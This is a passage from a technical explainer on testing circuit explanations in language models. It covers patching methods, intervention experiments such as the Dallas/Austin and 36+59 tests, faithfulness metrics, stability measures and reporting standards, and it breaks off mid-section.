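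Researchers can also use a graph to predict the layers in which a change should matter. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" mostly affect "DAG" through other features in layer 13 and later. Suppressing the "Analytics" features should therefore have more effect if those later features can change than if the intervention holds them fixed.

### Constrained, iterative and direct-effects patching

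A cross-layer transcoder feature writes to many layers, so adding its change at every layer while the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and the output of layer 2 helps produce the output of layer 3 in the original model. Changing layer 2 already changes layer 3, so adding the feature's own change at layer 3 makes the total change too large. The excess can become substantial over many layers.

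Constrained patching avoids this by fixing the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers. The software takes these outputs from the unmodified run, adds the feature's changes to them once, and holds them at the resulting values. Later layers calculate their outputs as usual. Features inside the range can't pass on further effects, so the researcher knows exactly what the intervention changed.

Iterative patching also recalculates the features inside the range. If the changed feature activates a second feature two layers later, the second feature's new output is included too. This captures more of the effect, but the software has to encode and decode the activations repeatedly, and the transcoders' errors can build up. Iterative patching is circuit-tracer's default, although Ameisen and colleagues consider constrained patching better for checking a graph's edges.

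Direct-effects patching freezes all features except those being changed, so the change can affect the output only directly, not by activating or suppressing other features.

| Method | What stays fixed | What can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | MLP outputs in the chosen range, apart from the planned change | Later layers |
| Iterative | Nothing apart from the chosen activations | Features inside the range, and later layers |
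| Direct-effects | All other features | The output logits |

In their constrained tests, Ameisen and colleagues also kept the attention patterns at their original values, as the graph does.

Suppose that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the logit for the answer. Setting A to zero is almost certain to reduce B, because the intervention uses the same weights as the graph and so lowers B's input by about the value of the edge from A to B. A fall in B is therefore weak evidence for the circuit, and the hypothesis should be judged by whether C and the answer's logit also fall.

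### The Dallas test on Gemma-2-2B

Hanna and colleagues used circuit-tracer to repeat, on Gemma-2-2B, an experiment that Anthropic had done on Claude. They made one graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas and another for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The first graph contained a group of Texas features and the second a group of California features. If Gemma-2-2B works out the state before the capital, replacing the Texas features with the California features should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

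They ran the Dallas prompt and used constrained patching over layers 16–21, which are late enough for all the chosen features to have an effect. At the position of "Dallas", they multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and set the California activations to 10 times their original value. The original value presumably comes from the Oakland prompt, since an inactive feature's activation would still be zero after being multiplied by 10.

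| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | At most 0.036 | 0.303 |
| San | At most 0.036 | 0.112 |
| not | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| the | 0.053 | 0.041 |

Before the intervention, Austin was at least 12 times as likely as Sacramento. Afterwards, Sacramento was about 3.5 times as likely as Austin. The logit difference between them shifted by at least 3.7 in favour of Sacramento. The probabilities of "not" and "the" hardly changed, so the intervention didn't simply damage all the model's predictions. "San" also fits, since it begins the names of several Californian cities.

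The paper's caption describes the Texas features as "ablated", but reversing and amplifying features is a much stronger change than removing them. Each version of the test would answer a different question:

| Change to the Dallas prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Set Texas to zero | How much the model relies on these features to answer "Austin" |
| Multiply Texas by −4 | Whether a strong push away from Texas changes the answer |
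| Set Texas to zero and California to its Oakland value | Whether the later steps follow whichever state is present at normal strength |
| Multiply Texas by −4 and California by 10 | Whether a strong push from Texas towards California changes the answer |

Hanna and colleagues ran only the last of these. Their result is good evidence that Gemma's answer can depend on a representation of the state. It doesn't show that the Texas features are necessary for the answer "Austin", or that California features at their normal strength would be enough to produce "Sacramento".

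The choice of layers also limits what the test can show. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, numbered from 0, so only the MLP layers from 22 to 25 could respond to the change. Within layers 16–21, the output of any features for naming a capital stayed fixed. The test therefore gives stronger support for a link between the state and the answer than for the steps in between.

The model may also reach "Austin" by more than one path. In Gemma's graph for a similar prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found the Texas step alongside "shortcut" paths that lead from Dallas to Austin without it. Removing the Texas features might therefore leave some preference for Austin. To measure the shortcut, a researcher could replace the Dallas features with Oakland features while holding the Texas features at their original values. If the logit for "Austin" still fell, some of the Dallas features' influence must have bypassed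 those Texas features.

The prompt is "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in the paper's text but "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in" in the label on its chart of probabilities, so anyone repeating the test should try both wordings.

Hanna and colleagues also tested whether Gemma-2-2B represents the language of a sentence separately from its subject. Given the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), the model normally continued "baloncesto en la NBA". They then multiplied the features for Spanish by −2 at every position except the special token that marks the start of the text, including positions added as the model wrote. The model switched to English but still wrote about basketball, continuing "basket for the Boston Celtics". This is the expected pattern, but it comes from a single pair of sampled continuations.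 Hanna and colleagues again call the change an ablation, although it reverses the features.

### What the 36 + 59 test supports

Ameisen and colleagues ran a more detailed test on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "calc: 36+59=" (correct answer 95). The graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 fed into a "6 + 9" feature, which then supported answers ending in 5.

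They reversed one group of features at a time:

| Features reversed | Effect |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The answer became 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | The answer became 91 |
| The approximate sizes of the two numbers | The size path weakened, but the last-digit path did not |

Reversing either last-digit group also suppressed the "6 + 9" feature and the later features for answers ending in 5. The features for a sum of about 92 stayed mostly intact. This matches the graph's prediction that the model calculates the last digit and the approximate size separately.

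Adding the remaining digit to itself could explain only one of the two exact answers. With the 6 suppressed, the model may have added 9 to itself, got 18, and kept the 8 to make 98. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 6 + 6 = 12 and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues point out this mismatch and say that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt". A prediction that the last digit would change while the answer stayed in the nineties would have passed both tests, but a prediction of the exact digit would have failed one of them.

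### Hanna and Ameisen's test of planning

Hanna and Ameisen's study of planning in language models is a good example of a test that can fail. A model might represent a word before writing it without using that representation to choose the words in between. They therefore count a model as planning only if a representation of a future word meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: it causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later.
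- Backward planning: it causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word.

For example, suppose a model represents "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas", then writes "is Austin". If removing that representation prevents the model from writing "Austin", the first condition holds. The second condition probably doesn't hold, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

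Hanna and Ameisen also show why finding a representation isn't enough to establish that the model uses it. They trained probes on a model's activations to predict which animal it would introduce in the next sentence of a story. The probes did fairly well on several models. But when the researchers replaced all the activations at the last token with those from a prompt that led to a different animal, that animal appeared less than 10% of the time.

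Their main experiments used the five Qwen-3 models from 0.6B to 14B on three tasks. In each, the model has to choose a short word that agrees with a later one:

| Task | Prompts | Example | Next word | Planned word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | 458 | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant |
| "is" or "are" | 360 | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 |
| "el" or "la" | 411 | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo |

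The second task separates planning from arithmetic. When the researchers supplied the verb, small models could still calculate the right number, but they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". They had the knowledge to do the task but didn't use it early enough.

The researchers selected planning features by rule to avoid choosing ones that happened to fit their hypothesis. Each feature had to be active on the last token of the prompt. It also had to either promote the planned word or its beginning, or have that word in at least five of its top 10 passages.

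They then set these features to zero on prompts that a model answered correctly, which should make it fail. They also multiplied the features by 5 on prompts that it answered wrongly, which should help it succeed. Both predictions held for prompts that needed "an". The changes had almost no effect on prompts that needed "a", probably because "a" is more common, so models tend to write it even without a plan.

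| Model | Performance when "an" is right | Performance when "is" is right | Planning features on "an" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Always writes "a" | Fails | Seldom any |
| 4B | Partly successful | Just below chance | Far fewer on failures than on successes |
| 8B | Better than 4B | Perfect | Far fewer on failures than on successes |
| 14B | Above 80% | Perfect | Many on both |

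Boosting the features improved the 4B and 8B models as well as the largest one. This suggests that the mid-sized models have a similar mechanism but don't always activate it. On the Spanish task, however, no model correctly chose "la" more than 60% of the time, and the interventions had little effect, probably because few planning features were active.

A simpler explanation for the English results could be that the "accountant" feature raises the logit for "an" directly, because their vectors point in similar directions. Hanna and Ameisen tested this with direct-effects patching, which freezes the other features. Setting planning features to zero then did less harm than it did without freezing, and boosting them hurt about as often as it helped. Much of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features, such as those for saying "a" or "an".

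The results for poetry were mixed. The researchers gave the models the first lines of 985 rhyming couplets. To change the rhyme, they multiplied the original rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and those from another couplet by 7. The larger models then wrote the new rhyme in up to 40% of cases, whereas they normally rhyme in about 60%. This supports the hypothesis that the models plan their rhymes in advance.

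To test backward planning, they removed the last word from the second line written under this intervention and from the model's original second line. They then pushed the model towards the new rhyme from both starting points. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have done better with the line written under the intervention. It did about equally well with both. The study therefore found little evidence of backward planning in couplets, even though changing the features had changed the rhyme. The result isn't conclusive, because the rule for finding rhyme features missed some of them.

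### How well graphs predict interventions

In their ablation tests on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also measured how removing each feature affected later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph, so features with more influence generally had larger effects. The comparison used only the sizes of the effects and influences, not their signs, so it doesn't show how often the graph correctly showed whether one feature activates or suppresses another.

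Graphs are less reliable for predicting a change's effects in layers further from it. The researchers made the same small changes in the original model and the local replacement model, with attention patterns frozen in both, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The mismatch grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. Checking each step separately is therefore safer than changing an early feature and looking only at the final answer.

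### Why a successful test can mislead

Strong interventions can push a model into states it never reaches on ordinary text. Transcoder features that use ReLU can't have negative activations, so every negative multiplier produces a value outside their normal range. Adding a large vector also increases the norm of the residual stream, and normalisation then shrinks everything else in it. "Austin" could lose probability for this reason even if the Texas features normally mattered little. A change may also work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as in the subspace patching illusion.

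Researchers often make strong changes to features because weak ones have little effect. Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to multiply features by negative numbers to change an answer, and when they added features, they amplified them well beyond their usual activations. They suspect that their interventions capture each mechanism only partly. In the acronym test, for instance, multiplying the single feature in the group for saying "A" by −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, while multiplying it by −5 had a clear one. The effect at −1 could be minor because this group contained only one feature, while the group for saying "D" contained six.

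A better approach is to try several strengths and report them all. The evidence is stronger if the answer changes gradually from zero ablation onwards than if it changes only at −20.

**Choosing the strength after seeing the results** creates another problem. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect, and Hanna and Ameisen found their rhyme multipliers by manual search. Suppose a researcher tries 10 strengths and six layer ranges, and irrelevant features have a 2% chance of producing the desired answer at each setting. If the 60 settings were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be:

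1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70

Neighbouring settings tend to give similar results, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be much higher than 2%. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the settings on one set of prompts and testing them on another.

An intervention that freezes attention patterns can miss a real effect. In the couplet study, Hanna and Ameisen found features that mark the end of a line of poetry. When they multiplied these features by −5 at the end of the first line, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly. The features probably help later attention heads find the end of the first line, so a test with frozen attention could easily miss their role. Running the intervention once with attention frozen and once with it free to change would show how much of the effect depends on where the heads attend.

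### Self-repair can hide a component's importance

When a researcher ablates a component, later ones may compensate for it, which is called self-repair. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small do this. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 0.7 of the lost contribution, but it may not hold for transcoder features, so it would be a mistake to correct every result by that amount. Ameisen and colleagues warn that initially inactive features could similarly dampen an intervention.

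A researcher can estimate self-repair in a circuit by ablating a feature twice, once with the later components frozen and once with them free to respond. Suppose the logit difference falls by 2.0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The later components have offset 1.2, or 60%, of the direct loss. This is a net figure, because some components may have increased the loss while others reduced it.

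Because of self-repair, a small effect from ablating a component doesn't prove that the component is unimportant. If the graph contains several features that could do the same job, it helps to ablate them separately and then together. If ablating either of two features alone lowers the logit difference by 0.2, but ablating both lowers it by 3, they are probably backups for each other.

### Choosing controls

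The most useful control changes random features by the same total amount as the features being tested. For comparison with planning features, Hanna and Ameisen changed the same number of random features, chosen from those active on the last token. Boosting the random features didn't improve the models' performance, and setting them to zero only occasionally harmed it. But changing the same number of features doesn't guarantee the same total change, because some features have larger activations or longer decoder vectors.

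To correct for this, the researcher can add the vectors from all the changed features and measure the length, or norm, of the total. If the Texas features produce a vector of length 30 and a random set produces one of length 12, multiplying the random change by 2.5 makes the lengths equal. The random features should come from the same layers and token position. They need to be active on the prompt, since multiplying a zero activation has no effect.

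Comparing the real intervention with one random set of features isn't enough, because that set might have an unusually large or small effect. With 99 random sets, the researcher can rank the real intervention among them. If the chosen features had no special role, the real intervention would have a 1 in 100 chance of having the largest effect. A researcher who searches for a better strength or layer range has to run the same search on the random sets.

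Random features may be too weak a control, since most have nothing to do with geography. A stricter control for the Dallas test would be to suppress features for another state, or for Texan culture rather than location. The researcher can also suppress the Texas features while asking the model for the capital of France. If "Paris" loses as much probability as "Austin" did, the intervention has probably damaged the model's ability to name capitals in general.

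Finally, the same settings need to work on other cities and states. A researcher could choose the strength using 10 states, then test it unchanged on the other 40 and record both successes and failures. They could then check whether the failures have something in common, such as a city so closely associated with its state capital that the model can take the shortcut.

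## Measuring how faithful a circuit is

Changing a few features tests only individual steps of an explanation. To measure how much of the behaviour the whole circuit accounts for, researchers usually use a single faithfulness score, which depends on the ablation as well as the circuit.

### The normalised score

Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as:

faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated model) ÷ (full model − fully ablated model)

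Each term is a score on the task, usually the average logit difference. A result of 0 means that the circuit does no better than a model with every component ablated, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Here is the same circuit under two kinds of ablation:

| Ablation (all numbers invented) | Full model | Fully ablated model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 ÷ 3.2 = 0.81 |
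| Resample | 3.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 ÷ 4.0 = 0.35 |

The circuit has the same heads and edges in both rows. Only the values outside it differ, but one row looks like a success and the other like a failure.

Papers also use different formulas for faithfulness. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for the indirect-object (IOI) circuit, which is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. The same formula would give 83% and 28% here. Other papers report the distance between the circuit and the model, so lower is better.

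The normalised score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a feature circuit in Pythia-70m, a very small model, and scores of 0.07 and 0.23 for two circuits in Gemma. A score of 3.48 means that the circuit favours the expected answer far more strongly than the model does, so it isn't better than a score of 1. The circuit probably lacks features that weaken this preference in the model. As the researchers added more features, the scores moved slowly and unevenly towards 1.

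### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses only as backups. Wang and colleagues check for this with a second criterion, completeness. If a researcher removes the same components from the circuit and from the full model, the two should still behave alike, whichever components those are. Suppose a circuit includes a name mover head but not its backups:

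| Removed from both (all numbers invented) | Full model | Circuit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| The name mover | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The circuit looks faithful in the first row, but the second row shows that it is incomplete.

Minimality requires every component in the circuit to matter. Removing components one at a time is too crude a test, because a backup head seems useless until the main head is removed. Wang and colleagues therefore count a component as necessary if removing some set of other components makes it important. Researchers have to sample sets or search for bad cases, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test.

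The whole model is perfectly faithful and complete, so neither score means much without the circuit's size.

### How the ablation changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two measured faithfulness in the same way. The studies differed in the units they ablated, the replacement values and the token positions. Some also ablated the circuit itself instead of everything else, or restored clean values instead of destroying them.

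Miller and colleagues then rescored the hand-made IOI circuit. The original test had replaced whole heads with their mean values, at token positions the circuit specified.

| Change to the method | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from single prompts instead of means | Lower, though the drop was statistically significant only for whole heads |
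| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the two averages | Much higher |

Ablating a head changes the input to every later component, while ablating an edge changes the input to only one. The IOI circuit is defined as a set of edges at particular positions, so ablating edges at those positions is the closest test of it. The median score in that test was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this concerning and suggest that a different score might have led the original researchers to include different edges.

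The order of averaging affects the result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 2.0 ÷ 2.25 = 89%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (75% + 200%) ÷ 2 = 138%. A prompt on which the full model has almost no preference can produce an enormous percentage, and some of the IOI prompts reached tens of thousands of percent.

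Even with the method fixed, scores varied widely from prompt to prompt. Scores for the middle half of the IOI prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Scores for the 200-feature circuits that Chen and colleagues built for Gemma-2-2B also varied, with an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.46.

Miller and colleagues think the ablation partly defines the task, so they don't recommend one for every purpose. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to supply it. Mean ablation over similar prompts leaves that information in place, so the circuit only has to identify the right name. This is a good reason to state the question before choosing the ablation, but it doesn't make scores from different papers comparable.

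Mueller and colleagues' later benchmark, MIB, uses fixed corrupt prompts so that methods can be compared, though only on one version of each task. The CircuitKIT library shows results from several ablations side by side. Other researchers compare a circuit with random circuits tested in the same way.

### How MIB scores circuits of many sizes

Adding edges usually brings a circuit closer to the full model, so a high score at one size is weak evidence that a search method works well. Mueller and colleagues therefore take circuits of different sizes from each method, limited to 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and so on up to 50% and 100% of the model's edges. They plot faithfulness against size and measure two areas. CPR is the area under the curve, and CMD is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1.

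The following example uses only four sizes:

| Share of edges (all numbers invented) | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.24 |

Method B has the better CPR because its circuits perform the task more strongly than the full model does. CMD counts that excess as an error, so method A has the better CMD. CPR is therefore suited to finding components that support a behaviour, and CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour.

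Both areas depend mostly on large circuits, because sizes from 50% to 100% take up half the width of the plot and sizes up to 10% take up only a tenth. If faithfulness stays at 0 until half the edges are in place and then rises evenly to 1, the CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Mueller and colleagues' random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The circuits that people can read often have less than 1% of the edges and barely affect either metric, so the left end of the curve is worth checking too.

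To compare different kinds of circuit, MIB converts their sizes into numbers of edges. A head counts as all its outgoing edges, and part of a head's output counts as a proportional fraction of them. If a head has 300 outgoing edges and the circuit keeps 64 of the 768 numbers in its output, that part counts as 300 × 64 ÷ 768 = 25 edges. Circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers do poorly under this rule, probably because each head or layer adds so many edges to the count.

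*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalise a method for a correct discovery. Methods that rank components by absolute score also pick up those that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, and these lower a small circuit's faithfulness and raise its CMD. But a small circuit that contains negative name movers and few of the heads they counteract does behave differently from the model. Its high CMD correctly reflects that difference, but is a poor guide to whether the method found real components.

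### Testing methods on models with a known circuit

Nobody has a known correct circuit to check results against in an ordinary language model, so some researchers build models whose circuits they already know. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, instead trains networks to follow a chosen program even when researchers swap activations between inputs, and discourages them from using components outside the intended circuit.

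When the true edges are known, a researcher can measure how well a method ranks them above the rest. A low score clearly shows a problem with the method, unless the list of true edges is wrong for the test. The list was wrong in this way in Conmy and colleagues' tests on Tracr models, where the search missed the parts that used only each token's position. The list included those parts because they are necessary under zero ablation, which destroys positional information. The search used resample ablation, which leaves that information intact, so the parts were unnecessary.

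When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the correct circuits and to search for them, all three search methods they tried recovered the circuits perfectly. So even in a compiled model, the "true" circuit depends on the ablation.

Success on these models may not carry over to ordinary ones. A compiled transformer is tiny and each part has a clear function, whereas an ordinary language model has overlapping features and backup heads. InterpBench's models are more realistic because their weights come from gradient descent, but their training separates the circuit from the rest of the model more cleanly than is likely in a language model.

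Mueller and colleagues' results show that the ranking of methods on a model with a known circuit can differ sharply from the ranking on a real one. On their model with a built-in IOI circuit, patching every edge individually scored 0.28 for separating the true edges from the others, where 1 is perfect and randomly scoring the edges gave 0.44. On the natural IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the same method had the best CMD of all the methods they tested. They suggest that they may have used too few prompts for this method because it is so slow.

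### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score tests which parts belong to a circuit. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests what those parts do. The researcher states what information each component carries, then replaces the component's activation with its activation on another prompt for which that information is the same. If the hypothesis is right, the replacement should make no difference. The procedure works back from the output and applies the same rule to each component's inputs, so different parts of the model run on different prompts.

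For example, suppose the hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads pass on only where the repeated name first appeared. Patching from a prompt that repeats a different name in the same place should then leave the logit difference unchanged. In Wang and colleagues' test, it fell from 3.55 to 2.45, so the hypothesis is incomplete.

This test is stricter than ordinary ablation because naming the right heads isn't enough to pass it. But a vague hypothesis still passes easily. For example, no replacements are allowed under the hypothesis "this head carries everything in the prompt". A full test also has to treat every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues describe the approach as often intractable because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing one claim at a time is a practical compromise.

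### Statistical tests on published circuits

A score such as 0.87 has no obvious pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: with the circuit ablated, the rest of the model's performance should have no relationship to the full model's.
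- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

They applied these to two Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found by hand.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
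| Indirect object (IOI) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem. A circuit that scores 3.5 on every prompt where the model scores 3.6 would fail the equivalence test, because it never outscores the model. Passes should also be read with care, because the tests assume equivalence and independence by default, and a circuit passes if there is too little evidence against the assumption being tested. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

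The minimality results are more practical. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the greater-than circuit and about 20% from the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

They also ran an easier test, comparing the circuits with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than even random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, probably because a random circuit of that size is likely to lack something essential. The induction and documentation circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the edges. This shows that the circuits aren't arbitrary, even if they fall short of the ideal.

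Measuring the damage from removing a circuit was less reliable. For IOI and greater-than, ablating only the circuit, using values from corrupt prompts, did more harm than ablating the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that this kind of damage is not enough to judge a circuit.

### Stability when the prompts change

All of these tests take the circuit as given, but a different sample of prompts might have produced a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for EAP-IG and related methods. They used the IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks, with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To simulate new samples, they drew 100 sets of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search on each.

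The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 60 have an index of 60 ÷ 140 = 0.43.

The circuits varied substantially with nearly every change, including resampled prompts, paraphrases, different corruptions and different settings. Part of the variation comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every edge on IOI in GPT-2 small, the same edge's effect differed a lot between prompts. Gradient-based estimates add their own errors, and choosing a cutoff adds further variation. If the last edge in the circuit scores 0.051 and the next scores 0.050, a slightly different sample can swap them.

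Circuits may vary between prompts because the model handles different sentences in different ways, rather than because of noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits and recommends searching for them separately. It also introduces CEAP, an alternative to EAP-IG. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models, CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's and overlapped at least as much across resampled data. Some of the instability therefore comes from the search method and can be reduced.

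### CircuitKIT's six diagnostics

In July 2026, Seth and colleagues published results from CircuitKIT that combine several of these checks. The library reports six diagnostics:

- Patching: faithfulness when everything outside the circuit takes its value from the corrupt prompt.
- Ablation: faithfulness when zeros or means replace everything outside the circuit.
- Stability: the overlap between circuits from different samples of prompts.
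- Robustness: whether the patching score holds for paraphrases, added distractions and other corruptions.
- Baselines: how the circuit compares with random components, or those with the largest weights, in the same number.
- Generalisation: how well the circuit performs on a related task.

They ran EAP-IG on six model families. Ablation here means zero ablation.

| Model | IOI: patching | IOI: ablation | IOI: stability | Greater-than: patching | Greater-than: ablation | Greater-than: stability |
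|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The patching scores are all at least 0.91, but the ablation scores range from 0.24 to 1.00. The IOI circuits in Gemma and Phi-2 look equally good when judged by patching alone.

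The high patching and stability scores are less impressive than they seem because these circuits are very large. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit keeps 371 of 528 heads and MLP layers, or 70%. Two random selections of 70% would share 49% of the components and together cover 91%, for an expected Jaccard index of 0.49 ÷ 0.91 = 0.54. The stability scores of 0.80 to 0.92 are well above this chance level, which is the relevant baseline rather than 0. The circuits' size helps to explain why Seth and colleagues found stable circuits where Méloux and colleagues, who compared sets of edges, did not. The stability scores also come from only three samples of prompts.

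The choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a variant of EAP called EAP-GP scored 1.00 for patching and 0.22 for ablation, while contextual decomposition (CD-T) scored 0.89 and 1.00. A circuit can also score well on both tests without resembling the published, hand-made one. None of CD-T's 15 highest-ranked components, 12 of which were MLP layers, was among the 15 heads that Seth and colleagues took from the hand-made circuit.

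The two tests differed most on a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. With corrupt values outside the circuit, it recovered 85% of the model's tendency to refuse. With zeros outside it, the score was −2.61, and the model was more likely to comply than refuse. CircuitKIT uses the corrupt prompt as the zero point for both tests, so a negative score means the circuit did worse than the full model does on the corrupt prompt. Software that limits scores to between 0 and 1 would have reported this as 0 and hidden the reversal.

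A good patching score may also be a poor guide to practical use. Seth and colleagues compared ten methods for deciding which parts of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to delete. Methods with higher patching scores tended to leave the model less accurate on a set of yes-or-no questions (rank correlation −0.78). This result covers only one model and one task, so it doesn't establish a general rule, but it is a reason to measure such effects directly.

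### Whether a replacement model responds like the original

Feature circuits raise a further problem because the graph describes a replacement model, whose error terms guarantee that it matches the original model on the chosen prompt. Mechanistic faithfulness is a stronger requirement, under which both models should respond alike when a researcher disturbs them in the same way.

Suppose part of the original model squares its input, so an input of 3 gives 9. A replacement that doubles the input outputs 6, but adding a fixed error term of 3 makes it match the original. If the input rises to 4, the original outputs 16 but the replacement outputs 8 + 3 = 11. The original's output rises by 7 and the replacement's by 2, a difference that comparing their outputs at 3 could not have revealed.

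When Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 after one layer. That is far above chance in a space with many dimensions, but it leaves a substantial error. Even if the replacement's change were rescaled to fit the original's as well as possible, it would miss about 36% (1 − 0.8²) of the squared size of the original's change.

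Cosine similarity also ignores size, and the mismatch in size was worst in later layers. If the original changes by (3, 4) and the replacement by (1.5, 2), their similarity is 1 even though the replacement's response is half as large. The test also froze attention patterns, so it doesn't cover errors that arise when a disturbance changes where heads attend.

### What a circuit paper should report

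Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their ablation precisely, and Méloux and colleagues ask for routine measures of stability. Together with the other tests, this suggests a minimum set of results:

- The logit differences for the full model, the circuit and the fully ablated model, with the formula that combines them.
- The replacement values, the units and token positions ablated, and the order of averaging.
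- Faithfulness under at least two ablations, without limiting the scores to between 0 and 1.
- The circuit's size as a share of the model, and a curve of faithfulness against size that includes very small circuits.
- The spread of scores across individual prompts, using prompts that played no part in finding the circuit.
- The effect of ablating the circuit and leaving the rest intact, and the share of its edges that can go without loss.
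- The scores of at least 100 random circuits of the same size.
- The overlap between circuits from resampled prompts, next to the overlap expected by chance, with separate figures for each prompt template.
- For a feature circuit, the share of influence from error nodes, and a comparison of how the original and replacement models respond to the same disturbance, in both direction and size.

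## When the evidence fits more than one explanation

Different circuits, or different interpretations of the same circuit, can do equally well on all of these measures. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. Similarly, an explanation of a circuit is identifiable if no other explanation passes the usual tests. In networks small enough to check completely, thousands of explanations often pass.

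### How many explanations fit one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks to compute logical functions. One of them computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. That network has only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit.

They first ran each part of the network with everything else deleted and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. To interpret these circuits, they then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found 45,543 readings that fitted the activations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

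To see how one neuron can have two readings, suppose it simply adds its inputs:

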